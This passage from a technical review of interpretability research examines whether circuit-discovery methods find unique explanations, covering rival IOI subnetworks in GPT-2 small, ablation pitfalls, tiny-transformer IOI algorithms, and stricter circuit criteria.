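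The λs set the weight of each term. The fidelity term penalises wrong answers, and the sparsity term penalises keeping many connections. The completeness term penalises a subnetwork if the rest of the model can still do the task without it. The overlap term is new, and discourages the search from reusing the connections in R, a subnetwork that it has already found:

overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the connections e in R

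Here E is the set of all connections, and σ turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. Reusing a connection is penalized but allowed.

On IOI, this search produced two subnetworks that do the task perfectly:

| | Subnetwork A | Subnetwork B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the model without the subnetwork | 46.2% | 45.8% |

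The two circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that occur in either. Two random sets of connections of the same sizes would share about 46. Accuracy here is the share of sentences on which the correct name scores higher than the repeated one, so guessing would give 50%.

Without the overlap penalty, two searches from different random starting points shared 18.5% of their connections. Chen and colleagues point out that a researcher could mistake this overlap for evidence that the method is stable. With the penalty, they also found pairs of accurate subnetworks for several grammar tasks and for the docstring task, with overlaps of 5% to 11%.

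Chen and colleagues then ran the IOI search 20 times with the penalty. The subnetworks averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 connections, of which only 11 appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches were not converging on a common core.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the count alone. If each search had an 85% chance of including some important connection, that connection would appear in all 20 subnetworks only about 4% of the time. Such a strict count missed a lot when Bayat Makou and colleagues compared copying circuits found under five conditions. In their largest model, the connections common to all five recovered only about 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while those shared by most conditions recovered nearly all of it. The 11 shared IOI connections also reach an accuracy above 90% by themselves.

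### The three-connection subnetwork

Chen and colleagues reduced these 11 connections to three, which form a chain. The first runs from the input to the first MLP layer, the second from that layer to the values of head 10.7, and the third from head 10.7 to the output. With everything else set to zero, this chain is right on 86.7% of sentences. They also removed its connections from the otherwise intact model:

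| Connections removed | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

No single connection is necessary, but the three matter as a group. Removing all three from the subnetworks found earlier lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. When the researchers barred the search from using any of the three, it found no subnetwork with accuracy above 80%.

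Chen and colleagues got around this by searching separately on the two orders of names, and for each order they found accurate subnetworks that lack the three connections. This is weaker evidence for a rival circuit, because the task is easier when the order is fixed. If the receiver always comes first, a subnetwork can succeed by always outputting the first name, but that strategy fails when the orders are mixed.

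### Does the intact model rely on these subnetworks?

Chen and colleagues distinguish their subnetworks from backup heads, which take over when researchers ablate other heads. They argue that the subnetworks are all present and active when the model runs normally. But they measured each subnetwork's accuracy with about 96% of the model's connections set to zero.

A subnetwork can do a task on its own without contributing to it in the intact model. Suppose we change the weights of h₃ and h₄ in the toy network to 1 and add a fifth neuron that subtracts their total from the output. If we keep only h₃ and h₄, the network still gives the right answer every time. In the intact network, the fifth neuron always cancels them, so the answer comes entirely from h₁ and h₂.

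Chen and colleagues have evidence against this simplest case. Removing h₃ and h₄ from the toy network would leave its accuracy at 100%, while removing A or B from GPT-2 small lowers accuracy to slightly below chance. But the search rewards subnetworks for this drop in accuracy, and it could satisfy its two requirements with different connections, some that produce the answer in isolation and others that the rest of the model can't work without.

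The same figures are also evidence that A and B do not support the task independently. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place, yet the model can no longer do the task. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to both subnetworks, which makes the two less distinct than an overlap of 4.1% suggests, or B works only when researchers silence the rest of the model, which otherwise prevents B from producing the right answer.

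The three-connection chain probably works differently in isolation than in the full model. Head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover Head, normally attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers that name's score. In the isolated chain, nothing feeds the head's queries or keys, so it must attend to all positions equally. The chain would then solve IOI by counting names, because the head would lower each name's score once per occurrence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" would usually end up ahead. This account follows from how the chain is wired, but Chen and colleagues did not test it.

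The removal results also suggest that the intact model doesn't depend on the chain. Removing any one connection breaks the chain, but accuracy stays above 99%. Something else must cause the sharp fall in accuracy after a second connection is removed.

Zero ablation can also make neurons seem to carry information about a particular input when they actually supply a nearly constant signal. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) demonstrates this with 12 neurons in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, which answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the original 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, so they weren't supplying information about a particular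 city.

Several experiments could help decide whether GPT-2 small relies on B:

- Leave the model intact and change only what B's connections carry, using activations from a sentence that repeats the other name. If the model relies on B, its answer should shift more than when the same change is made to random sets of connections.
- Compare the activations inside B when it runs alone with those in an ordinary run. If they differ greatly, B's success in isolation is weak evidence about the intact model.
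- Repeat the search with activations from other sentences in place of zeros, and require each subnetwork to match the model's logit difference on individual sentences.

### Rival sets that may share one mechanism

Yavuz also tested for rival circuits while the rest of the model was working normally. Three small language models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from the first-step question, whose answer is "Simba", into the run on the full question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference.

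A single mechanism could still explain this result. The neurons' effects roughly added up, and a subset only had to push the total past the point where the preference changed. If 12 neurons each contribute 1 and the change requires 4, any four are enough. There are then 495 smallest sufficient sets, many pairs of which have no neurons in common, even though all 12 neurons could be doing the same job. The results fit this account. Separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference was weak, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the cut-off between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is exploratory.

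Chen and colleagues offer a related explanation for their rival circuits. Their proof assumes that each removable part adds a roughly fixed amount to the logits. If there are more possible subnetworks than distinguishable total effects, at least two subnetworks must have almost the same effect. Because the proof also assumes that both stay close enough to the full model, they give the same answers.

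The proof guarantees less for GPT-2 small than the experiments might suggest. In the proof, the removable parts are the model's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, and these 156 parts have at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ subsets of any one size. If we record one number per sentence and can distinguish ten values of it, 46 sentences have 10⁴⁶ possible results, so two subsets no longer have to give the same results. The proof therefore gives a reason to expect rivals only on very small test sets, and the evidence for rivals on larger ones comes from the experiments.

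### A different algorithm for the same task

Different models can also solve the same task in different ways. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny transformers on a symbolic version of IOI. For example, the correct answer after "John Mary John" is "Mary". The models had no MLPs or layer norms, and their residual stream had eight dimensions.

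A model with one layer and one attention head gave each name a probability of about 50%. Adding a second head to the layer raised accuracy to 100%. The first head attends about equally to the two opening names and raises both their scores. The second attends to the repeated name and to the opening name that differs from it, and its output points mostly towards the right name and away from the wrong one. In idealised form, the two outputs add up like this:

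| | Right name | Repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| First head: sum | +1 | +1 |
| Second head: difference | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | 0 |

The heads' roles overlap somewhat, since the second head's output also points partly in the direction of the sum. With six names there are only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them, so the perfect score doesn't show that the model can handle sequences outside its training data.

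Adhikari also trained a model with two layers and one head in each, which performed similarly but worked differently. Its first head gathers information at the repeated name, and this information affects both where the second head attends and what it copies. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries eliminated almost all of the model's accuracy, and removing it from the values lowered accuracy by about 93%. The one-layer model's two heads can't pass information to each other because they work in parallel.

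Researchers therefore can't infer a model's algorithm just from its ability to do IOI. They also can't assume that it uses the simplest algorithm that gives the right answers. Adding a sum and a difference is simpler than the circuit in GPT-2 small, but researchers used path patching and found that the model passes information through heads in several layers. Chen and colleagues claim that a single model contains several algorithms, but Adhikari's results don't show this, because each of the tiny models may have only one.

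### Predicting, choosing and simplifying

One response to rival circuits is to accept several explanations, provided that each lets researchers predict and control the model. Similarly, a mechanic can use either of two accounts of an engine if both correctly predict what each repair will do. On this view, uniqueness matters only if an explanation is also supposed to provide understanding.

A and B don't meet this standard. If A fully explained how GPT-2 small does IOI, removing connections outside A should make little difference. But removing B lowers accuracy to 45.8%, even though it leaves 1,062 of A's 1,158 connections in place. Researchers couldn't use either subnetwork to predict the effect of removing the other, so the two explanations, as they stand, would not be a reliable guide to editing the model.

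A second response is to make the criteria stricter. Chen and colleagues' tests of two other search methods on IOI suggest that this removes some rivals. They repeated each search with different random choices and counted the connections that appeared in every run:

| Search method | Criterion | In every run | In any run | Share in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Replace other activations with zeros | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
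| ACDC | Replace them with activations from other sentences | 174 | 608 | 29% |
| Edge Pruning | Choose the right name | 35 | 644 | 5% |
| Edge Pruning | Match the model's probabilities for all tokens | 226 | 787 | 29% |

Each method's results were much more consistent under the second criterion, though still far from perfectly so. Chen and colleagues suspect that matching all the probabilities makes Edge Pruning retain connections unrelated to IOI, so some of the added consistency may have nothing to do with the task. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes another strict criterion, a guarantee that the circuit stays stable when the examples used to find it change.

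A 2026 series of forum posts tested how far interventions can narrow down the candidates. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Several circuits had perfect accuracy. Some had the same number of connections arranged differently, so choosing the smallest would not leave a single circuit. Adding noise to the inputs or scaling them up did not clearly distinguish the two leading candidates either.

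The researchers next changed the activations of individual neurons in the full network and in each circuit:

| Neurons changed | New values | Result for the two leading circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | Normal | One matches the full network slightly better |
| Inside the circuit | Extreme | Both pass, as do most other circuits |
| Outside the circuit | Normal | Both pass |
| Outside the circuit | Extreme | Both fail, as do all other circuits |

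Extreme values inside the circuit were uninformative, probably because the neurons' outputs level off and hide any differences.

Treating each circuit as a single unit gave a clearer result. The researchers copied either the whole circuit's activations or those of all the other neurons between runs on different inputs. Several circuits tied for the best score when the researchers copied the circuit's own activations. Only one had the best score when they copied the other neurons' activations, which tests whether anything relevant remains outside the circuit. But different sets of connections among that circuit's neurons all received the same score, so the interventions identified a set of neurons without determining which of the connections between them belong in the explanation.

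A third response is to explain the model at a coarser level, where some differences between rivals disappear. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches of their largest model produced copying circuits that shared only 21% to 27% of their connections, yet worked equally well on one another's data. The connections shared across conditions tended to involve previous-token heads and, in the larger models, induction heads. So "previous-token heads feed induction heads" may be a stable explanation even if no exact list of connections is.

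The same approach doesn't clearly reconcile A and B. They share 64.2% of their components, compared with 4.1% of their connections. But each subnetwork uses around 70% of the model's components, and two random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 54%, so most of the agreement comes from how many components each one includes.

A coarse description can also be too general to explain a particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single neurons. The component circuits were consistent across examples of a task, but circuits for different tasks contained largely the same MLP layers. The neuron circuits differed between tasks, but varied too much between examples of the same task to characterise it. Researchers who use a coarser description to eliminate rival circuits should check that it still distinguishes IOI from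 unrelated tasks.
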